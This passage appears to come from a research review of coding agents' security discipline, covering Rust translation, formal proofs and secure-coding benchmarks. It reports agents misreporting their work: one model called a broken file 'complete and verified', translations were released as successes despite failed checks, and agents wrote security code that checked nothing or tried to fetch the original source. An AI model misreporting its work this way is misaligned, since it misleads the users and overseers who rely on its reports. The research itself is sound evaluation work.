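These results are old for this field, since all four models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved memory errors. People have this weakness too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues gave human programmers a false first impression of a program, and broken conventions similarly hampered Soloway and Ehrlich's experts. Nobody tested people on the same renamed functions, so the experiment can't show that models rely on names more than people do.

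### Newer models and misleading comments

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) repeats the rewording test with four newer models: GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each worked as an agent that could explore, compile and run the code. The test covers 42 real memory flaws in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors but lets programmers bypass some of its protections. The researchers prepared up to three versions of the code containing each flaw, ranging from the whole software package to a single function. They also added repaired versions where they existed, making 173 programs in total.

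The average F1 score for locating the faulty lines was 21.0 on the original code. Neutral rewording, such as new variable names and rewritten loops, lowered it by half a point, which is not a clear difference. Misleading comments and names lowered it by 5.6 points, or about 27 percent. Claude's score fell most, from 23.2 to 12.8, while the declines for GPT and Gemini were small enough to be due to chance.

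This result looks much better for the models than the Juliet result, but their low starting scores make the two hard to compare. The four models correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable 56 to 65 percent of the time, and always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 55 percent. Rewording can't lower a model's score much if the model finds few flaws to begin with, but these scores still had some room to fall, because misleading cues lowered them. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three open models on the original programs, and the same kinds of change then lowered their scores by 44 to 77 points. Rewording therefore does expose memorised answers, and the four newer models showed no clear sign of relying on them.

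Most of the models in Face/Off coped when code was renamed neutrally but made mistakes when the new names were misleading. The 2026 models show a weaker form of the same pattern on real memory flaws. *RUSTMIZAN* also reports that a Claude Opus model scored about 40 on the flawed programs, while the original four models scored 24 to 30. The lower scores therefore no longer show what the best models can find, but *RUSTMIZAN* tested misleading cues only on the four weaker models.

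### What Rust's compiler takes over

In C, whoever writes the code has to keep every memory access inside its buffer. In Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, handles most of this work. Each piece of data has one owner, a variable responsible for it, and other parts of the program can only borrow it. The compiler tracks this borrowing and rejects any program that might use data after its owner has released it, a bug called use after free. Ordinary references can't be null. If an array position isn't known until the program runs, the compiler adds a check that stops the program when the position is outside the array.

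The following Rust code contains the same arithmetic mistake as the C version.

```rust
let mut buf = [0u8; 16];

if len <= 16 {
    buf[..len].copy_from_slice(&src[..len]);
    buf[len] = 0;
}
```

When `len` is 16, the last assignment stops the program without changing neighbouring memory. That may still be serious, because an attacker who can stop a program can take down a service.

Some jobs need operations that the compiler can't check, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware directly. Rust allows them inside a block that begins with the keyword `unsafe`. Replacing the last assignment with

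```rust
unsafe { *buf.as_mut_ptr().add(len) = 0; }
```

brings back the write to the seventeenth byte. The line uses a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address as in C, and the writer is once again the only one counting.

A model that writes Rust without unsafe blocks therefore gets most of memory safety from the language, whether or not it understands the rule about terminating zeros. Its own discipline matters inside unsafe blocks and in ensuring that the program still works as intended, which the compiler does not check.

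### How much unsafe code remains

Translators that follow fixed rules preserve the C almost line by line. The best known is C2Rust. *Heimdall* (2026), a paper on translating small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, calls C2Rust's output functionally correct but "pervasively unsafe". Language models can depart further from the original. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) says that callers should be able to use every translated function without `unsafe`, and that functions should receive buffers as slices instead of bare addresses. A slice is a reference to a stretch of memory that carries its own length. This style makes the code safer, because the compiler can check an access only if it has the length.

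Bedell and colleagues counted the raw-pointer accesses, unsafe type conversions and lines of unsafe code that remained after translation into Rust. They had three OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and o3-mini, translate seven standard Unix tools, such as `head` and `tail`. By their account, an earlier system had made only 24 percent of lines and 8 percent of type conversions safer. Their method gives the model relevant passages from Rust's documentation and from explanations of compiler errors. This generally improved both correctness and safety, and several programs ended up with no raw-pointer accesses or unsafe conversions. The researchers also compared the models' reports of safety improvements with what the compiler confirmed. This check is useful because a model can report an improvement it hasn't made.

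*ENCRUST* (2026) starts from C2Rust's output and has a model write a safe replacement for one function at a time. The system keeps a replacement only if the program compiles and passes every test. If a function keeps failing, C2Rust's unsafe version stays. Where the tests are good, this keeps out functions that look safe but are broken. The leftover unsafe code is probably concentrated in the functions that are hardest to translate, so a low count of unsafe lines may understate the remaining risk.

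### Safe code that does something else

Nearly every developer of such a translator reports how many translations pass some check of behaviour. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined how good those checks are. Of 34 translators based on language models, 11 had released both the original C and their Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on the same generated inputs and compared everything they produced.

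All 11 systems had released faulty translations. The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. The causes varied widely, as four examples show.

| Translated code | Result in C | Result in Rust | System's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal number for n = 3 | 15 | 9 | Passed |
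| Packing the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46 into one number | 775,475,992 | 337 | Failed, but released as a success |
| `tail -c 3` | Last three bytes | Last three lines | Passed |
| Appending one byte of "hello" | "h" | "hello" | Passed |

The second and fourth examples look like competent Rust. C widens a byte to a larger integer before shifting it, so that four bytes can fit side by side in one integer. The Rust code does the same shifts on single bytes, where they have no effect, and then adds the bytes up. In the "hello" example, the C function takes the length as a separate argument because a C pointer doesn't include one. The Rust version takes a slice, as good style recommends, and is memory-safe, but it appends too much because it uses the slice's own length and ignores the argument.

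The Rust translation of the hexagonal number program is wrong, but it passed the stricter of the system's two checks. The C code computes n(2n − 1) and the Rust code computes n². These are equal for n = 0 and n = 1, the only values the check was set to draw for the C code, so it could not have caught the error even if it had compared the results. It never compared them, because it ran the Rust code with 12 and the C code with 0 or 1. According to Hassnain, no results were compared in any of the 90 passes recorded for that check.

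For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the fault. Checks that compared the full output on such an input caught the fault.

The totals have several caveats. Several of the systems date from 2024 and 2025 and used models that are now old. Fifty-four of the defects appear only on malformed or extreme inputs, and in 12 others the Rust matches a bug fix or an expected result that the C does not. A language model helped group the failures into defects, and a human checked the grouping on a sample of 12. But the re-test probably missed many faults. It caught between 20 and 91 percent of the bugs that Hassnain planted in translations to test it, depending on the system. The study also measured only behaviour and did not count unsafe code.

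Some researchers want to replace such tests with proof. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compiles both programs into the same intermediate language and then proves that the Rust refines the C. A program refines another if everything it can do is something the other was allowed to do:

behaviours(Rust, x) ⊆ behaviours(C, x) for every input x.

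The C standard sets no limits on what a program may do after an out-of-bounds write, so a faithful Rust translation has to match the C program only on inputs where the C behaviour is defined. A length of 16 makes the faulty C code write out of bounds, and a Rust version that stops at that point counts as a correct translation. Hassnain's re-test likewise ignored differences on inputs where the C had no defined behaviour.

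### Proofs about memory errors

The proof method can also apply to C programs without translation. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs by Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such proofs have historically taken experts years.

The starting point was fuzzing, a way of testing in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries, using small test programs that pass the input to a library function. A fuzz test that finds no crash in a billion inputs leaves open what the next one will do. Claude's proofs cover all inputs up to a size limit. If P is one of the compiled test programs, the theorem has roughly this form:

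for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P run on x exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a condition the programmer has said must hold). The proofs cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

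OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes about 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and it prepared fixes. Some of the theorems are therefore about repaired code and would have been false of the original.

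The guarantee is strong, but it doesn't cover library functions that the tests never call, larger inputs or programs compiled for other processors. A program can also exit normally with a wrong answer, so even the translation that appends all of "hello" could satisfy such a theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), posted three weeks earlier on a verification company's blog, had made the general point that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the world in which the program runs. The company sells help with those decisions, but the check that never reached its comparison shows that the problem is real.

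These proofs are the best evidence so far that a model can do the underlying work. In the rewording tests, a model could be right about a flaw for the wrong reason, but Rocq accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A confident explanation, a reassuring comment or a variable called `checked_len` doesn't affect the result. A proof that fails to account for the seventeenth byte is rejected, however expert it looks.

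The same strictness limits what the proofs reveal about habits. The theorem had to hold "for every input", so Claude had to consider a length of exactly 16, and the checker rejected any attempt that skipped it. A disciplined engineer considers that case even without a theorem to prove. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained far more of the reworded flaws when the prompt named the weakness, so models may do much better when something directs their attention than they do by default. The proofs therefore don't show whether Claude would count the bytes if a user simply asked for a function that copies text, with no checker to reject mistakes.

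## What coding agents secure when nobody asks

Unlike a theorem, most requests for software don't state which inputs matter. Whoever writes the program has to notice, for instance, that an uploaded file might be malicious. Secure-coding benchmarks test whether models notice such risks by requesting working software and then attacking it.

### From snippets to whole features

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub's Copilot complete short C and Python programs at points where security mistakes are likely. About 40 percent of the security-relevant completions were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. *BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, covers whole web backends, the programs that run on a website's server. Its tests attack the running program, for instance by checking whether an upload to a service that converts ZIP files can make it disclose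 a secret or overwrite files.

Vibe coding means telling an agent what software should do and accepting its code with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested the security of such code with SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests in real Python projects. Developers had once written each feature with a vulnerability and later repaired it. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and used tests from the repair to check for the old flaw.

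The best performer on functionality, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework, produced a working feature for 57.0 percent of the requests but a working and secure one for only 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One was a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's function returned immediately. The repaired original does a dummy calculation first, because an attacker who measures response times can otherwise find out which usernames exist. The immediate return looks efficient to a reader who isn't thinking about attackers.

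These agents did get a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also named the exact weakness class, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When the agent first chose the likely classes from a list, that share reached 14.5 percent, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent. The agent chose about seven classes per task and still often missed the relevant one.

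### 150 vulnerabilities at three scopes

*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, from October 2026, covers seven languages and omits the reminder. Of its 150 vulnerabilities, 115 come from public records of flaws in open-source projects. For the other 35, five security experts built Java applications based on flaws in their own companies' code.

Each vulnerability yields three tasks. In the first, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, an average of 155 lines. In the second, it rewrites the entire files containing those functions (1,782 lines on average), and in the third, a large part of the project (4,120 lines on average). The researchers capped the third task at about 8,000 lines, so it rarely covers the whole of a large project. For nine vulnerabilities, the cap left no room for anything beyond the flawed files.

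A specification that never mentions security can still accidentally require the flaw or reveal the repair. To avoid this, the researchers had one AI agent draft each specification without seeing the repair. A second agent, which had the repair, rewrote any clause that was not true of both the flawed and the repaired program. The human experts then checked every clause.

In one of the Java tasks, a service has to run the operating system's `mount` command, which attaches a storage device, with options and paths that users have stored. The specification gives the command but leaves the agent to choose how to start it. The agent can join everything into one line of text and hand it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If a stored path contains a semicolon and a second command, the shell will run that command too. The agent can instead pass the parts as a list, which no shell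 interprets. Both versions mount the device. Four of the six models passed a list, and two built the line of text.

The agents could build and run the project but had no network access. The researchers also deleted the project's version history, compiled copies and anything else that contained the missing code.

### Tests that a comment could fool

The collection that supplied the public vulnerabilities already had security tests, but the experts found them unfit for grading. Many only searched the source code for a keyword or error message, or checked that a package name appeared in a list, without attacking the program. One set passed after someone added a single comment line to the vulnerable code. Tests like these reward the visible style of a repair, so a model trained on them would learn to produce the text they check for.

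The experts therefore rewrote the tests to run the program, send an attack through the same entrance a real attacker would use, and observe what happens. As a check on the new tests, the researchers took each vulnerable program and pasted in every line of the repair as a comment. Applied to the 16-byte buffer, the control would look like this:

```c
/* if (len < 16) { */
if (len <= 16) {
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
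    buf[len] = '\0';
}
```

The compiler ignores the comment, so the program still writes a seventeenth byte. A grader that searches for `len < 16` would accept the program, while one that sends 16 bytes and checks the memory would reject it. If the commented version passed the security tests, the researchers dropped the task.

As two further controls, the repaired program had to pass both sets of tests, and an empty submission had to fail both. The empty submission revealed faults in eight tasks, which the researchers withdrew. In most of these, the service couldn't start without the missing code, so every attack failed.

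The same problem explains the choice of metric. Let Fₜ be 1 if the attempt at task t passes all the functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let Sₜ be the same for the security tests. Over n tasks, the functional-and-secure rate is

(1/n) Σₜ Fₜ Sₜ.

An attempt that does nothing can score on S but gets zero on the product. The rate also equals the share of tasks with working solutions multiplied by the share of those solutions that are secure. For Claude Fable 5, this is 0.911 × 0.276 = 0.251.

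### Results by model and scope

Each model had one attempt per task. The last column gives the share of the 150 vulnerabilities that a model avoided in all three tasks while producing working code.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
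| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate and the lowest functional-and-secure rate. Someone who accepts code once it works would have ranked it first.

Claude Fable 5 avoided 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities in at least one of the three tasks but only 18 in all three. If it had firmly learned the norm, the amount of code it had to write should have mattered less. Still, 18 is far more than chance would produce. Given its success rates of 22.0, 26.7 and 26.7 percent at the three scopes, it would have avoided only two or three vulnerabilities in all three tasks if the attempts were independent. The model evidently handled some flaws reliably, others hardly ever, and the rest inconsistently. Because it attempted each task only once, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from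 the scope and how much would appear if it repeated the same task.

The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 20.0 percent for single functions to 30.7 percent for the largest tasks, even though fewer of its solutions worked. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce what used to be there, whereas an agent designing a module chooses its own checks. They say this share stayed flat or rose with task size for every model, but their own figures show that it fell for three, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 22.7 to 16.0 percent. Their explanation may be right for GPT-5.6-Sol but not for models in general.

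Together, the six models secured 198 of the 450 tasks, while the best single model secured 113. A second model might therefore catch some of what the first one misses, but none of the six secured the other 252 tasks.

### The check in the loop and the password in the printout

The researchers sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families. The table pools all six models and all three scopes.

| Family | Vulnerabilities | What secure code has to do | Functional and secure |
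|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | Stay inside buffers, avoid released memory | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | Keep users out of other directories | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | Stop input from running as code or commands | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | Rebuild stored data without running it | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | Reject bad or excessive input | 14.6% |
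| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses or files | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | Withhold secrets from output | 0.7% |

The last figure corresponds to one success in 144 attempts. Memory safety had the best result, but only 44.2 percent of the working solutions withstood the attack. Within this family, the models avoided use after free in 61.1 percent of attempts, out-of-bounds writes in 44.4 percent, and integer overflows, in which a calculation exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, in 25.0 percent. These differences are only suggestive because each class had just three or four vulnerabilities.

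Two tasks show why the ends of the table are so far apart. In libheif, a library for reading images, some images are built from other images, and the code has to follow a list of references to find the original. The original code read the first entry without checking that the list had one. Five of the six models guarded against an empty list. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, which is how programmers usually write such a loop, and the record of its work contains no discussion of malformed files. GPT-5.6-Sol returned the first entry without a check, as the original code had, and its program crashed on every malformed image.

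The other task comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to write a nine-line structure holding a key and its password, with labels that control how each field appears when the tool prints its settings. The neighbouring code prints every field under its own name. All six models followed that pattern, so syft printed the password, including in reports that its users publish. Changing two labels to exclude those fields fixes the problem. Claude Fable 5 ran the program and reported that the section appeared in the output, as if this were intended. In the six records, no model mentions that the value is a password.

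Both solutions follow convention. In libheif the conventional loop contains the safeguard, and in syft the convention is the vulnerability.

### Thirty-three checks and a hostile file

The deserialization tasks include one in which an agent's diligence is easy to see. A Java service imports settings from a ZIP archive of YAML files. YAML is a text format for lists and named values, but it also lets a file name a Java class for the parser to create. The specification requires the service to parse each file "as YAML into a mapping" and leaves the method open. With SnakeYAML, the library the project uses, there are two obvious ways to do it:

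```java
new Yaml().load(text);
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor(options)).load(text);
```

In this project, the first line creates an object of any class named in the file, and the second rejects such requests. Both give the same result on an ordinary settings file.

Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven related files, then wrote a 207-line class using the first method. The normal build tool failed without network access, so Kimi-K3 compiled the project another way. It wrote its own tests and found that importing a corrupt archive would count as a success even though nothing was imported. The specification required an error in that case, so Kimi-K3 fixed the problem, extended the tests to 33 checks and submitted only when all of them passed.

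Kimi-K3's code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. The malicious files in those tests named classes that write files or contact another computer, and the service created objects from those classes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe parser, while Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same unsafe choice as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile.

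Kimi-K3 did more here than imitate the look of careful work, because its tests found a real fault that nobody had pointed out. But its 33 checks covered only well-formed and damaged files, not malicious ones. Checking against the specification and checking against an attacker seem to be separate habits, and Kimi-K3 showed only the first in this task.

### How 120 attempts failed

The experts read the records of 20 failed attempts per model and described a typical pattern for each model. They gave no counts, so the patterns are informed impressions.

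Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the flaw. The agents had no network access or project history, so the copies must have come from training. Fable 5 copied the flawed code word for word more often than any other model, although it had the best overall score. GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes also "optimized" a strict check into a more lenient one. In the C and C++ tests of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, GPT-5.6-Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts, but failed because those agents had no network access either.

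Such vulnerable code is literally expert work, since a professional wrote it and others reviewed it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that code exactly, including the flaw. Vulnerable versions may also have been public for years before anyone fixed them, so training data may contain more copies of the flaw than of the fix.

Other failures involved code that looked like a security check but had no effect. GLM-5.3 wrote checks that nothing in the program called, and tended to allow whatever an ambiguous specification didn't forbid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote validation code that didn't validate anything. In the YAML task, it dismissed the failed build as a network problem and reread its own file instead. In its closing message, it described the file as "complete and verified", although the file called a method that doesn't exist.

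Kimi-K3 generally implemented only what the specification spelled out. When its own tests revealed a security anomaly, it could dismiss the test as too strict in its written reasoning. Many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were programs that froze or became extremely slow.

### One sentence about security

The researchers repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for an implementation that met the functional requirements and was "free of any plausible vulnerabilities."

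| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Change in functional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The user's added sentence contains no technical information, yet it reduced failures in three of the models, so they must already have had the knowledge for many of the tasks they had failed. If discipline means following a norm without being asked, their failure to use that knowledge until asked is the clearest failure in the benchmark.

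Even so, more than half the tasks remained insecure. The researchers infer that the models lack knowledge of secure coding, which may be true for some tasks. But the vulnerability families that stayed near zero were information exposure and server-side request forgery, and these models are unlikely to lack the knowledge that programs shouldn't print passwords. More likely, the request for secure code didn't lead them to check what that particular field contained and who would read the output.

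### Good code or familiar code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* suggests that agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well", without anticipating how people will use or attack it. The ranking of the families fits this reading, because a bounds check is part of writing the surrounding code well, while that code usually doesn't show who may see what. Working longer didn't help. Three models took about twice as many steps per task as Claude Fable 5, which took the fewest, and they secured fewer tasks.

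Some of the evidence fits less well. In the `mount` task, Claude Fable 5 explained without prompting that it passed a list so that stored values could not inject commands, so it considered an attack at least once. The reminder also raised the memory-safety rates of GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 from 31–42 percent to about 50 percent. If bounds checks came automatically with good code, the reminder should have made little difference.

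"Writing it well" is also ambiguous, because it can mean writing sound code or writing code that matches its surroundings. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* separates the two by removing a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asking agents to fill the gap. The two tasks in each of its 20 pairs made the same request, but similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard in one and lacked it in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack failed.

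GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91.0 percent of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42.0 percent when it wasn't. Across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the drop averaged 35.4 points and ranged from 25.0 to 49.0. The experiment compares two deliberately arranged extremes, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary project with both good and bad examples.

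In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they had no need to consult. The average gap between secure and insecure neighbours was much smaller there, at 7.8 points. Neighbours with flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had no consistent effect. So the agents were copying how their neighbours handled a particular problem, securely or not, rather than lowering their general standard to match sloppy surroundings.

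When asked, the agents could often recognise that their code was flawed. The researchers took vulnerable C and C++ solutions from three of the models and asked the agent that had written each one whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. Asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5 percent. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the paired tasks had already shown that the surrounding code made the difference. Asking about bugs is also a cue, so the reviews show what the agents could find once someone directed them to look. Without that direction, they seldom warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8 percent of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five models never did.

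Telling the agents to be careful with existing code, or making a general request for security, narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks but did not close it. With the security request, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time beside secure code and 68.0 percent of the time beside insecure code. In the web tasks, agents told to be careful also benefited less from secure surrounding code than agents told to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, whether it was secure or not.

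A narrower reading than the benchmark's therefore fits the evidence better. When nobody asks for security, agents tend to write secure code where the familiar way of writing it is secure. That familiarity can come from training, as with the loop in libheif, or from the project they are working on, as with the labels in syft. Human programmers also copy from nearby files, and nobody gave these tasks to human programmers, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much more susceptible the models are.

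### Hard cases, refusals and unstated requirements

The score of about 25 percent comes from deliberately hard tasks, so it doesn't estimate how often coding agents write secure software in general. The researchers ranked the public vulnerabilities by the size of the repair and of the project, then took the hardest in each language while covering every weakness class. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 worked on 48 different tasks, five times each, and its code was functional and secure in 86.7 percent of the sessions, even though the prompt asked only for functionality. Both the model and the tasks were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

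Six of the 48 tasks never yielded code that was both functional and secure in five sessions, while the others almost always did. Retrying would have made little difference, at least on these tasks. A prompt that also asked for security raised the share of secure sessions from 87.1 to 91.2 percent but lowered the share of functional ones from 94.2 to 88.8 percent, so the share that were both hardly changed.

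Task selection also affects any comparison with people. Every public vulnerability in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* comes from code that human developers released, so the original developers score zero on those tasks by construction. A low score therefore isn't evidence that agents are worse than people, but beating zero doesn't show that they are better either, because other developers might have avoided the same flaws.

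Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts failed because Anthropic's content-safety system rejected them. The number is unknown, but it is at most 40, because an attempt that ends before producing working code fails the functional tests, and only 40 of the model's 450 attempts did. If all 40 were rejections that would otherwise have produced secure, working code, the share of attempts that did so would be 153 out of 450, or 34 percent. If those 40 had worked and been secure as often as the model's other working solutions, the share would be about 28 percent. Rejections may have made Claude Fable 5's narrow lead look smaller than it is, but they can't explain the gap between working code and secure code.

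It is harder to say whether an unstated requirement is fair. In one task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, agents had to write code that reads files at addresses supplied by users. The specification described how to follow links to a file but left out the requirement that the file be in the models directory. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server, including its list of user accounts. A contractor could reasonably reply that the client never specified which files were off limits. Some hidden tests probably require a decision that the client should make, even though the experts tried to remove such cases.

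That defence fails for memory safety. No client wants a program to write past the end of a buffer, so the requirement doesn't depend on a policy that only the client knows. The 34.3 percent memory-safety rate, on deliberately hard cases, is therefore better evidence about discipline than the near-zero figures at the bottom of the table.

### Newer models

The nearest comparison for newer models comes from Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents. Endor Labs extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and told agents to follow security best practices. The first two rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and the others from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

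| Agent and model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

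The last column has roughly tripled since Claude Sonnet 4, which shows that the models have improved at security and not only at writing working code. Even so, most working solutions from the newest models in the table are still vulnerable, despite the instruction. The company revised its scoring between the earlier and later rows, so small differences between them mean little.

Part of that revision concerned cases in which agents had passed by recalling the published repair, as Endor Labs' *Recall Not Reasoning* describes, or by finding it in the project's history or on the web. Compagna reports that reviewers removed 38 such cases for Claude Opus 5, 17 for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The company also keeps a few tasks whose tests require details that nobody would be likely to guess. It leaves them out of the score and treats a pass as a reason to look for recall. *Last Secure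 Code Benchmark* credits any solution that passes, so recall can lower or raise a model's score there, depending on whether the model remembers the flaw from one version of a project or the repair from the next.

### What a maintainer would merge

Withstanding one known attack is a narrow standard. An experienced engineer reviewing a change also considers whether it fits the project and will be easy to maintain. The software company Cognition tries to measure this with FrontierCode, whose tasks come from maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

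*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, the quality of the agent's own tests, unnecessary changes and style. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. To check the agent's tests, the graders run them on the original, faulty program. A test that passes there can't have detected the problem, even if it looks professional.

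One task required every warning to be printed through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. No test of current behaviour would find this fault, and the maintainer treated it as a reason to reject the model's change.

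Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version, some of them security repairs, and more criteria for thoroughness. The added criteria cover things the agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the user reports a bug and parallel code contains the same bug, the agent should fix both. When the benchmark appeared in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8, Grok 4.7 28.6 and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3. The same four models had scored closer together on the previous version, from 47.5 to 54.6 percent.

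These scores combine style and discipline. A change can lose points for clumsy naming or for a missing safeguard, and the total doesn't show which. The human standard behind the scores is a reference solution, which in 80 percent of the tasks differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's accepted code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

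FrontierCode also rewards agents for following a project's conventions, which is usually what a maintainer wants. In the paired C and C++ tasks, an instruction to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39–55 points. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria work against this by requiring an agent that finds the reported bug in a neighbouring function to fix it there too, whereas agents in the paired tasks often copied nearby bugs.

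## Training agents on secure code and on secure habits

If an agent writes secure code mainly where the familiar approach is secure, a developer can give it better examples to copy or teach it to look for risks itself. SecureVibe, a training recipe from September 2026, compares these approaches. One set of demonstrations contains only secure, working solutions, while another also shows an agent working out what could go wrong with a feature and writing a test for it. This is the closest published test of whether models learn the discipline behind expert work from demonstrations of it.

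### Security work that misses the risk

The researchers first ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller Qwen model on the SusVibes feature requests. On tasks where both models' code worked, the model that wrote less secure code planned and tested for the hidden risk less than half as often as the other.

They then examined 166 working solutions, all by GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded three kinds of behaviour. Planning meant naming a risk specific to the task and saying how to address it. Coding meant putting a real safeguard into the program. Testing meant writing or running a check aimed at security. Code comments and promises to test didn't count.

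For each behaviour, let a and b be the numbers of secure and vulnerable solutions that show it, and c and d the numbers that don't. The correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which is 1 if the behaviour and security always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the behaviour is more common in vulnerable solutions. The brackets give 95 percent intervals.

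| Behaviour | Aimed at any security risk | Aimed at the risk under test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.116 (−0.205 to 0.025) | 0.469 (0.297 to 0.612) |
| Planning | No clear correlation | 0.285 (0.111 to 0.443) |
| Testing | −0.194 (−0.298 to −0.065) | 0.199 (0.010 to 0.359) |

All three behaviours were associated with secure code when they addressed the right risk, but security testing in general was associated with slightly less secure code. An agent can evidently do a lot of security work unrelated to the flaw that matters, and a client who sees a file full of security tests can't tell whether they address that flaw.

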